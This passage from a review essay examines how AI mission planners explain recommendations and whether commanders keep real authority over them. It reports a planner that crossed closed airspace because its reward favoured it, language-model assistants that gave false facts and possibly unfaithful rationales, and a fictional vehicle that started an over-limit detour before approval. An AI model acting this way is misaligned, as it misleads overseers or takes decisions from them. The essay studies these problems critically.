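Bagci and colleagues ran into this problem with their own method, which recommends only plans that a learned risk model rates as acceptable. In one scenario, an attack on an air defence battalion, they trained the planner three times. Two of the three planners recommended standing down. While exploring, one of these had pressed the attack in 58 missions and broken a limit in 55, and the other had pressed it in 64 and broken a limit in 54. The third planner happened to find a low-level route that broke no limit in 200 test missions,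 so the simulator did allow an acceptable plan.

If no acceptable plan exists, the commander has to change the mission, the forces or the limits, but if the planner just hasn't certified one yet, more simulation might help, provided there is time. A message such as "no plan has passed yet, and the best candidate has 31 clean trials of the 59 it needs" would show that the second case applies.

A certified plan can also be useless. In another scenario, the planner found an attack that broke no limit in 200 missions but destroyed no targets. A commander therefore needs to see what a plan is likely to achieve as well as its violation rate.

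### Why a broken limit is not just another loss

In a scenario with a closed border, Bagci and colleagues trained an unconstrained planner on a reward that did not account for closed airspace. Its recommended plans crossed the border in all 600 test missions because crossing scored slightly better than staying out, by about 0.035 points on a scale where standing down scores about 0.34.

A gain and loss summary could describe the border route as "higher mission score, enters closed airspace." This makes the crossing sound like a drawback that the commander may choose to accept. If the rules of engagement forbid it, no gain makes the plan acceptable, and the planner should not offer it as an ordinary alternative. Loss aversion makes it worse to list a forbidden action as a loss, because a commander who has learned to discount stated losses might discount this one as well.

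It is better to answer "why not fly that way?" by naming the rule that forbids it. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, describe how this could work for a robot that patrols a nuclear waste store. An inspector asks why the robot can't go to a certain waypoint. The software tries the instruction internally, finds the rule that blocks it, and answers that the waypoint is closer to a storage drum than the robot is allowed to go. This answer doesn't suggest that a shorter patrol might justify approaching the drum. Luckcuck and colleagues have not implemented the design.

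The same distinction applies to the ammunition run. If the one-hour deadline is firm, the planner should report that the valley track misses it by ten minutes and is therefore excluded, not that the track takes 40 minutes longer. The commander could still ask whoever set the deadline to move it.

The type of limit affects what the planner can report. It can check before the mission whether a route crosses closed airspace, so it can report yes or no. Whether an aircraft will be lost depends on chance, so the planner can only report an estimated rate, an upper bound and the number of trials used to calculate them.

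The alternatives need the same checks as the recommendation. In tests by Bagci and colleagues, the plans recommended by a planner trained with one standard method broke a limit in 12 of 3,000 missions. When the researchers instead drew plans at random from those the planner might suggest, as a tool might do to offer alternatives, 174 of 3,000 missions broke a limit. With their own training method, the figures were 16 for recommended plans and 19 for randomly drawn ones. A planner that checks only its recommendation might report a loss against an alternative that is faster only because it breaks a limit.

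All of this works only if someone has told the planner about the limit. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, criticises current evaluations for relying mostly on tactical success and argues for also testing legal and ethical constraints.

### Plans and reasons from language models

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), an early planner of this kind from the US Army Research Laboratory, used a language model to produce plans within seconds from the mission, the terrain and a list of units. The user saw each plan as a map with a name and a short description, and could ask for changes in ordinary English.

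The model's instructions were to explain why each plan was feasible, suitable, different from the others and "acceptable", meaning that it balanced cost and risk with the advantage gained. A gain and loss summary describes the same trade-off. But the model had no measured cost to use in this explanation, because the template put it before the orders to individual units and the simulations ran only after the user had approved a plan.

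In simulations using a modified version of the game StarCraft II, the best version of COA-GPT averaged a total score only 3.4 percent below that of a human expert, but it had higher friendly casualties than the other methods. The score gave 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge, and took away 10 for each friendly unit lost. A plan could therefore score well despite heavy friendly losses. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that casualties were higher because COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, while the other methods could adjust throughout the battle. A summary calculated from these simulations could have reported the casualties as a loss, but the written rationale came too early to include them.

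*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that the simulation company CAE carried out with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Ten CAE employees directed a drone, a patrol boat, guards and other units to protect a sensitive site. A language-model assistant suggested the next step and gave reasons if asked.

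The assistant did not improve performance. When threats came quickly, participants investigated 67.1 percent of them with the assistant and 83.6 percent without it. They resolved about 42 percent either way. Eye tracking showed they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant and about a quarter less time watching the simulation. They rarely asked it complicated questions. These results are a reason to keep explanations short under time pressure, but Price and colleagues did not test a shorter version, and experienced staff might have coped better.

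Most of the assistant's suggestions seemed credible, but some of its statements were false. It placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water, and it confirmed that extra armed units were available when there were none. The study used older OpenAI models, so current ones may make fewer such mistakes, but the time needed to read the text would still be a problem.

The assistant also used one language model to write the overall plan, another to turn it into next steps, and a third to answer questions using their output. A participant who asked "why?" therefore got an answer from a model that had not made the plan.

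Ranking plans from their written descriptions can also give different results from simulating them. Huang and colleagues had a language model rank seven plans from their descriptions. Its ranking matched the simulator's for the best and worst plans, but it placed fourth a plan that came sixth in the simulation with severe losses. The human experts' ranking was closer, differing from the simulator's only in the order of the top two. Seven plans are too few to show how well either the model or the experts would do in general.

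### Whether a written rationale reflects what drove the plan

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how a system reached its output. If a planner ranks plans by a weighted score, a summary calculated from the same terms is faithful to that ranking, at least for the differences it includes. When a language model generates the plans, as in the system that Huang and colleagues built, the summary doesn't explain why the model generated them. A rationale that the model writes itself may not accurately reflect how it generated the plans or how the planner ranked them.

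Researchers can test a rationale by changing a single detail in the prompt. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model judges a person who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the added detail is that the person did so secretly. If this changes the model's judgement, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. For a mission planner, researchers could add a report that village leaders object to military traffic. If the planner then switches from the valley track to the river road but cites only the condition of the road, its rationale is unfaithful.

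Recent findings on language models in general are mixed:

- *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) cites earlier tests that found low faithfulness across models. In its own tests, changes in wording shifted what models reported about their internal state, although the state itself stayed the same.
- *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) is more encouraging. It asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, then checked whether it did. Each doubling of model size came with a 12-point increase in the success rate.
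- *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, and that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision. It also considers existing tests unsuitable, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations when it gets the same prompt twice.
- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions about faithfulness can vary with the task and the model, and treats the validation of these tests as an open problem.

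The result on model size suggests that the strongest current models may give better explanations of their decisions than the older models in COA-GPT and the UK study. But even if a model can find one change that would reverse its decision, its explanation may omit other factors that mattered. None of these works tested a military planner.

For now, a commander can use a model's rationale as a list of things to check, but not as evidence that the plan's gains outweigh its losses. In a safer design, the planner would calculate the gains and losses, and the language model would only put them into words. Fouilhé and colleagues took a similar approach in their study of planning a family's afternoon.

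### When the simulator is wrong

Even a correctly calculated summary is only as good as the estimates it uses. Huang and colleagues ran the same seven plans against three versions of the simulated opponent. The success rates of two of the plans show how much the opponent matters:

| Simulated opponent | Plan 1 | Plan 3 | What a summary would report for Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not predict aircraft movements | 62% | 84% | 22 percentage points more likely to succeed than Plan 1 |
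| Predicts movements, standard training | 90% | 50% | 40 percentage points less likely to succeed |
| Predicts movements, trained to focus on high-value aircraft | 53.3% | 53.3% | No difference |

The plans did not change, but Plan 3's largest gain could become its largest loss. A different plan also had the highest success rate each time. Huang and colleagues suspect that decoys misled the second opponent. They prefer the third because it is stricter, meaning that plans generally succeed less often against it. But a strict opponent is not necessarily realistic. If the simulated enemy is more capable than the real one, commanders may reject good plans. The researchers did not compare any of the three opponents with human opponents or real battles.

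Some simulator errors do little harm to a comparison because they affect both plans. If every journey really takes 20 percent longer than the simulator predicts, the ridge road takes 36 minutes and the valley track 84. The valley track is still slower, by 48 minutes instead of 40. An error that affects only one plan is more serious. If the simulator leaves out an enemy drone over the valley, the real chance of detection there might be 45 percent instead of 10. The summary would read "30 percentage points less likely to be detected" when detection is actually 5 points more likely on the valley track.

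Running more simulations doesn't correct this kind of error. Fifty-nine trials without a violation support a violation rate of at most 5 percent in the simulator, and Bagci and colleagues used the same simulator to train and test their planners. *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods* (Harradon, Golan and colleagues, 2024) reports a simplified simulation model that runs about 10,000 times faster than real time. This could let a staff examine many more plans, but every run would repeat any errors in the model.

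A planner can at least check whether its summary depends on one set of assumptions by repeating the comparison against several plausible opponents. It could then report the range, for example, "Plan 3 is anywhere from 40 percentage points less likely to succeed than Plan 1 to 22 points more likely, depending on how well the enemy predicts our movements." The staff would then know that intelligence about the enemy's air defences could settle the choice.

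## Whether an explained recommendation leaves the decision with the commander

A commander who may reject a planner's recommendation has formal authority over the decision, but effective authority also requires alternative plans, time to consider the recommendation, and enough knowledge to reject it for a reason. A summary of the largest gain and largest loss helps mainly with knowledge, because it shows the commander a loss that they can refuse to accept. The planner still selects the criteria, the alternatives and which differences to report.

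### Formal and effective authority

Decision authority is the recognised power to choose a plan, together with responsibility for the choice. Military doctrine links this power and responsibility. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian Defence Force's doctrine, which lists five elements of command: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership.

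Software that only recommends leaves all of this formally intact. On the ammunition run, the commander can refuse the valley track whatever the planner recommends. But suppose the vehicle has to leave in 30 seconds, the screen shows only the valley track, and nobody has told the commander what the 10 percent chance of detection is based on. The commander can still refuse, but has no other plan to switch to and no particular reason to refuse. If the ammunition arrives late, the commander is still accountable.

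Similarly, the airline pilots who accepted Hanover without considering the traffic were free to divert elsewhere but had no reason in mind to do so.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that effective authority is missing. What matters is whether the commander would have refused a bad plan.

### The usual elements of meaningful human control

In debates about autonomous weapons, the phrase "meaningful human control" describes something close to effective authority. It has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues draw on two earlier reviews to list four elements that most definitions share. The definitions concern weapons, but they fit a mission planner fairly well:

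| Element | What it requires | What a gain and loss summary contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Informed users | People have enough training and experience to decide well, and the system gives them clear, reliable information | One benefit and one cost, which take seconds to read |
| Means and time to intervene | People can change the system's settings or stop it, and have time to understand the situation first | A little reading time saved, but no new way to intervene |
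| A predictable system | Designers build the system well and test it extensively | Nothing, since a badly tested planner can produce an equally neat summary |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the system at every stage, from design to disposal | A record of the cost that the commander accepted |

That record could be used unfairly. It shows that the commander knew about the 40-minute delay, which is relevant if the outpost runs out of ammunition. But if the vehicle causes trouble in the village on the valley track, the record might make it look as if the commander had considered everything, even though the planner had no criterion for the village. A fair record would also show who chose the criteria.

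### The case for command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think the aim for machines that can act on their own should be "meaningful human command" rather than human control. They base this on mission command, a practice many Western armies endorse, in which leaders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to work out how. The human commander would set the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the machine would choose its actions within those limits.

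They give several reasons for the change:

- Constant supervision needs a constant communications link, which an enemy can disrupt.
- Waiting for a human to approve each step gives up the speed that makes autonomous machines useful.
- Armies already assign responsibility through command. A senior officer answers for a subordinate's operation without directing every step of it.

They also reject the idea that autonomous machines create a gap in accountability. People decide to build, approve and deploy each machine, so a chain of human decisions always lies behind what it does.

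Under this proposal, a commander could use the gain and loss summary to decide whether to accept a plan and to set limits on how the machine may change it later.

### A casualty evacuation by unmanned vehicle

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional story. An attack leaves a soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander turns to an unmanned ground vehicle. The vehicle's software offers three routes to the field hospital:

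| Route | Main advantage | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | Fastest | Highest risk of detection, and could expose the rest of the unit to enemy fire |
| Off-road, partly under trees | Moderate risk of detection | Debris often blocks the way |
| Hidden by the terrain | Low risk of detection | Slow, steep and narrow, and could drain the vehicle's power |

For each route, the commander sees the expected time, the chance of detection, the energy needed, the chance of a breakdown and an estimate of the mission's complexity. The commander tries different settings, for example to see how speed affects the chance of detection, and then picks the route under the trees.

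Under the order, the vehicle must put concealment ahead of speed. If its exposure rises above normal limits, it must report at once. If a deviation from the route adds more than 5 percent to the total travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey, and notifies the commander, who agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The best detour adds 7 percent, so the software sends a message, but it doesn't get through because the vehicle is in a communications dead zone. The vehicle starts the detour immediately. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

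Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as mission command working properly, since a good human subordinate would have done the same.

### Objections and replies

By the time the commander approved the detour, refusing would have meant turning the vehicle round with a badly wounded soldier on board. The commander therefore had formal authority over the detour but little effective authority.

A defender of the proposal could reply that waiting for an answer would also have been bad for the soldier. That is a good reason to let the vehicle act, and also a reason for the commander to decide beforehand what it should do if the link fails. The order could have said, "If you cannot reach me, take any detour that adds no more than 10 percent. Otherwise, return to where you last had a signal." The vehicle would have taken the same detour, but the commander would have made the decision.

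The 5 percent rule also needs tighter wording. If the journey takes an hour, 5 percent is 3 minutes and the detour takes just over 4. If the detour comes on top of the earlier slowdown, the total delay is 9 to 10 percent. If the software checks each deviation separately, three deviations of 4 percent would add 12 percent without triggering a report. A limit on the cumulative delay would prevent this.

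A harder problem is whether a machine can interpret a commander's intent, and a fictional story can't show that it can. "Prioritise concealment over speed" ranks the two but doesn't specify how many minutes a given reduction in risk is worth, so the software still has to decide that. Human subordinates get vague orders too, but they share training and experience with their commander. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't carry over to machines, but argue that a commander's confidence in a tested machine can be enough, provided the machine stays within defined limits and people oversee it. They also say that nobody has yet defined or measured a machine's understanding in this sense.

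Their answer on accountability is only partly convincing. They are right that people are responsible for every machine, but they place accountability with the military unit as a whole. That could make it hard to establish who answers for a badly chosen weight: the commander who issued the order, the official who certified the software or the engineer who set the default.

### What the planner still decides

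A gain and loss summary supports the commander's authority to a limited extent, because a commander who reads "40 minutes longer" can reject the recommendation over the added time.

The evacuation shows how much a short summary could leave out. A summary recommending the route under the trees over the open ground would probably say that this route lowers the risk of detection but takes longer. It would omit the debris, which caused the trouble. The fictional commander had a fuller description of each route.

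The choice of alternative can also settle the matter before the commander reads anything. Suppose a commander on the ammunition run would accept one minute of delay for each percentage point of detection avoided. By that standard the ridge road is best. The planner recommends the valley track and compares it with one other route:

| Alternative shown | What the valley track offers | Commander's response |
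|---|---|---|
| Ridge road | 30 points less likely to be detected, 40 minutes slower | Refuses, and takes the ridge road |
| Quarry track | 20 points less likely to be detected, 15 minutes slower | Accepts |
| River road | 5 points less likely to be detected, 5 minutes faster | Accepts |

In two of the three cases, the commander accepts the valley track for a sensible reason but gets the wrong plan by their own priorities. The quarry track is Pareto-optimal, so this can happen even without a weak alternative that makes the recommendation look better.

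The threshold for a notable difference has a similar effect. If the vehicle can't refuel at the outpost, the 8 litres of fuel that the summary omits could decide whether it gets back.

Human staffs also filter information, so a planner shouldn't be expected to show everything. But in the US Army's procedure, the commander approves the criteria before the staff compares the plans. A commander could likewise approve a planner's criteria, along with its scales, its threshold and its rule for choosing the alternative. This takes time, but mostly before the mission, when the commander has more of it.

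### Letting people change the weights

A more direct remedy is to let people tell the planner what matters. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Thirty students and researchers, only one with military experience, each directed four simulated unmanned vehicles to find and track targets and, when the rules of engagement allowed, destroy hostile ones.

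The planner could give priority to covering new ground, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. One group of ten people could choose any combination of these priorities. A second group could choose only one at a time, and a third used a planner with fixed weights. A selected priority got a weight of 1. Unselected priorities got 0.05, except destroying hostile targets, which got 0 so that the planner would not schedule strikes without permission.

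Everyone completed two 20-minute missions. In one, the rules of engagement stayed the same, while in the other they changed every five minutes. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, the thesis behind the paper, gives the full results. Averaged over both missions, they include:

| Measure | Fixed weights | One priority | Any combination |
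|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.6 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 75% | 80% | 95% |
| Unknown targets correctly relabelled after new intelligence | 43% | 70% | 78% |
| Targets found | 81% | 89% | 87% |

People who could combine priorities were significantly more confident and more aware of what was happening, on both awareness measures, than those with fixed weights. They did not differ significantly in targets found, area searched, time spent tracking or targets destroyed. The tests of confidence and awareness treated each person's two missions as independent, so those results are somewhat less certain than they appear.

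Higher confidence without better results could mean that people feel in control of a planner they have barely influenced. The improvement in awareness makes that less likely here. Some participants still felt excluded, and one who could combine priorities wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

### How an interface can weaken a veto

Under the changing rules, nobody was allowed to destroy a target in the first ten minutes. The group with fixed weights couldn't give the planner this rule, so it kept prompting them to approve strikes. They could refuse each one, but the button for refusing also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. All ten used it at least once, and many never changed the labels back, so vetoing strikes left them with less accurate information about the battlefield. Clare left this group out of the comparison of targets destroyed in that mission.

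The flaw may also have lowered the group's score for relabelling unknown targets, but it can't explain the whole gap, because the group also did worse in the mission where the rules didn't change (40 percent, against 65 percent for people who could combine priorities).

Three people destroyed a target during the forbidden period, although every strike needed their approval. All three were in the group that could choose only one priority at a time. Clare and colleagues suspect that this interface required too much adjustment, because its users changed priorities about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for people who could combine priorities. That is plausible, but if the three violations had been distributed among people at random, all three would have occurred in the same group about 9 percent of the time.

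### Whose goals count as success

Mission performance is an imperfect measure of how much authority a commander keeps. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned drone missions. They were encouraged to maximise target value and minimise time. By those two measures, the best plans came from a version of the planner that didn't let people change the weights. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had also applied their own tolerance for risk.

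That could be a mistake for an operator with fixed orders, but it is part of the job for a commander with the authority to decide how much risk to accept. A score based on the planner's original goals would wrongly count it as poor performance by the commander.

Adjustable weights also leave some choices with the designers. The MIT researchers chose the five priorities to match the results they planned to measure. Participants could not add a sixth, such as staying away from a village.

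### Seeing what a change of weights does

People can't use weights well if they don't know their effect. *What Impact do my Preferences Have?* (Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson, 2024) presents OBJUST, a framework that combines adjustable weights with explanations. Users move sliders to compare criteria two at a time, and the software converts these comparisons into weights. It then maps the best route for those weights next to the best route for each criterion alone, with a table of costs and a short written explanation.

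In their example, a robot can take either of two routes:

| Route | Travel time | Collision cost | Intrusion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.41 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2 |

OBJUST divides each figure by the lowest available for that criterion, then adds up the weighted results, and the lowest total is best. If collisions get half the weight and the other two criteria get a quarter each, A scores 1.50 and B scores 1.29, so B is better. If all three count equally, A scores 1.33 and B scores 1.39, so A is better. The recommendation switches from A to B when collisions get more than about 37 percent of the weight and the other two criteria split the rest equally. A user can find that point by moving the sliders.

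Seven people tried OBJUST while thinking aloud. All seven said that seeing the best route and comparing it with others helped them cope with the problem's complexity, and four said the same of the written explanation. In earlier interviews, without the tool, nobody could satisfactorily explain why a route was best unless only one criterion counted. The participants' approval is weak evidence because this was a pilot without a comparison group and four of the seven had helped specify what the tool should do.

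Sliders can work quickly when there are few criteria. Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, asked 24 people to pick robot routes that matched written commands, such as a path that was both quick and safe. With sliders or a palette for mixing colours, the trade-offs people chose were at least 90 percent similar to the intended ones. Drawing a route by hand was slower, less accurate and more work, but it would let a commander create a route the planner never offered.

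The routes a commander can choose with sliders also depend on how the software converts the settings into a route. A weighted sum can never select the quarry track, but Shaikh and Goodrich's software looks for the Pareto-optimal route whose balance of advantages is closest to the balance on the sliders. On the ammunition run, with time and detection set equally, that method would select the quarry track, so a commander who wants a compromise could get one.

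### Whether training and testing matter more

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations mainly help the people who design and repair military AI. People who use it in combat gain more from training with a well-tested system until they can predict what it will do. A short explanation may leave out the factor that is about to cause a mistake, and a full one takes too long to read.

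Wood compares a complex AI system to a military dog. A handler can't see into the dog's mind but knows from long experience when it will behave. A written account of the dog's habits wouldn't help a stranger much. Wood also cites the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew trusted their system too much and worked with it badly, and Wood doubts that better explanations would have prevented the disaster.

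Wood relies on cases and analogies, and no experiment in the article compares training with explanation. In the convoy experiment, a short reason made people less complacent, which counts against Wood's argument in one respect. Wood also mostly discusses AI that nobody can fully interpret, whereas a gain and loss summary can come directly from the planner's scores.

Still, training can teach a commander things that a summary can't. A commander who has used a planner in twenty exercises may know that it underestimates journey times after rain, and so doubt an estimate of "forty minutes longer" that a newcomer might accept. Wood warns that armed forces might treat explainability as a "check box". If an army bought a planner because it explains its recommendations, and then cut back on exercises, its commanders could become less able to overrule the planner.

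### Official rules up to December 2026

Official rules protect formal authority more clearly than effective authority, and they focus mainly on weapons. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A planner that recommends a supply route doesn't meet that definition, nor does one that proposes a strike for a person to approve, even if the person has ten seconds to decide.

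Other official wording is just as general. Hepworth and colleagues report that the United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) calls the existing framework of norms "contested and incomplete". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the US definitions need an update.

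In 2026, the Trump administration has pushed the military to adopt AI faster, while lawmakers have sought firmer limits. In June, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The same month, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). A Senate committee approved such rules in July, but a committee vote does not make them law (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). In December, a Pentagon memo set deadlines for establishing a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines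 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Purchasing rules may affect planners more than any of these, because they influence what the software has to do. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI project through the Defense Department's process for buying software. They found that guidance on human oversight is scattered across supplementary documents rather than built into the paperwork each project must produce, so every purchasing office interprets it differently. An office that wanted commanders to be able to see a planner's weights, change them or add an alternative would probably have to write those requirements itself.
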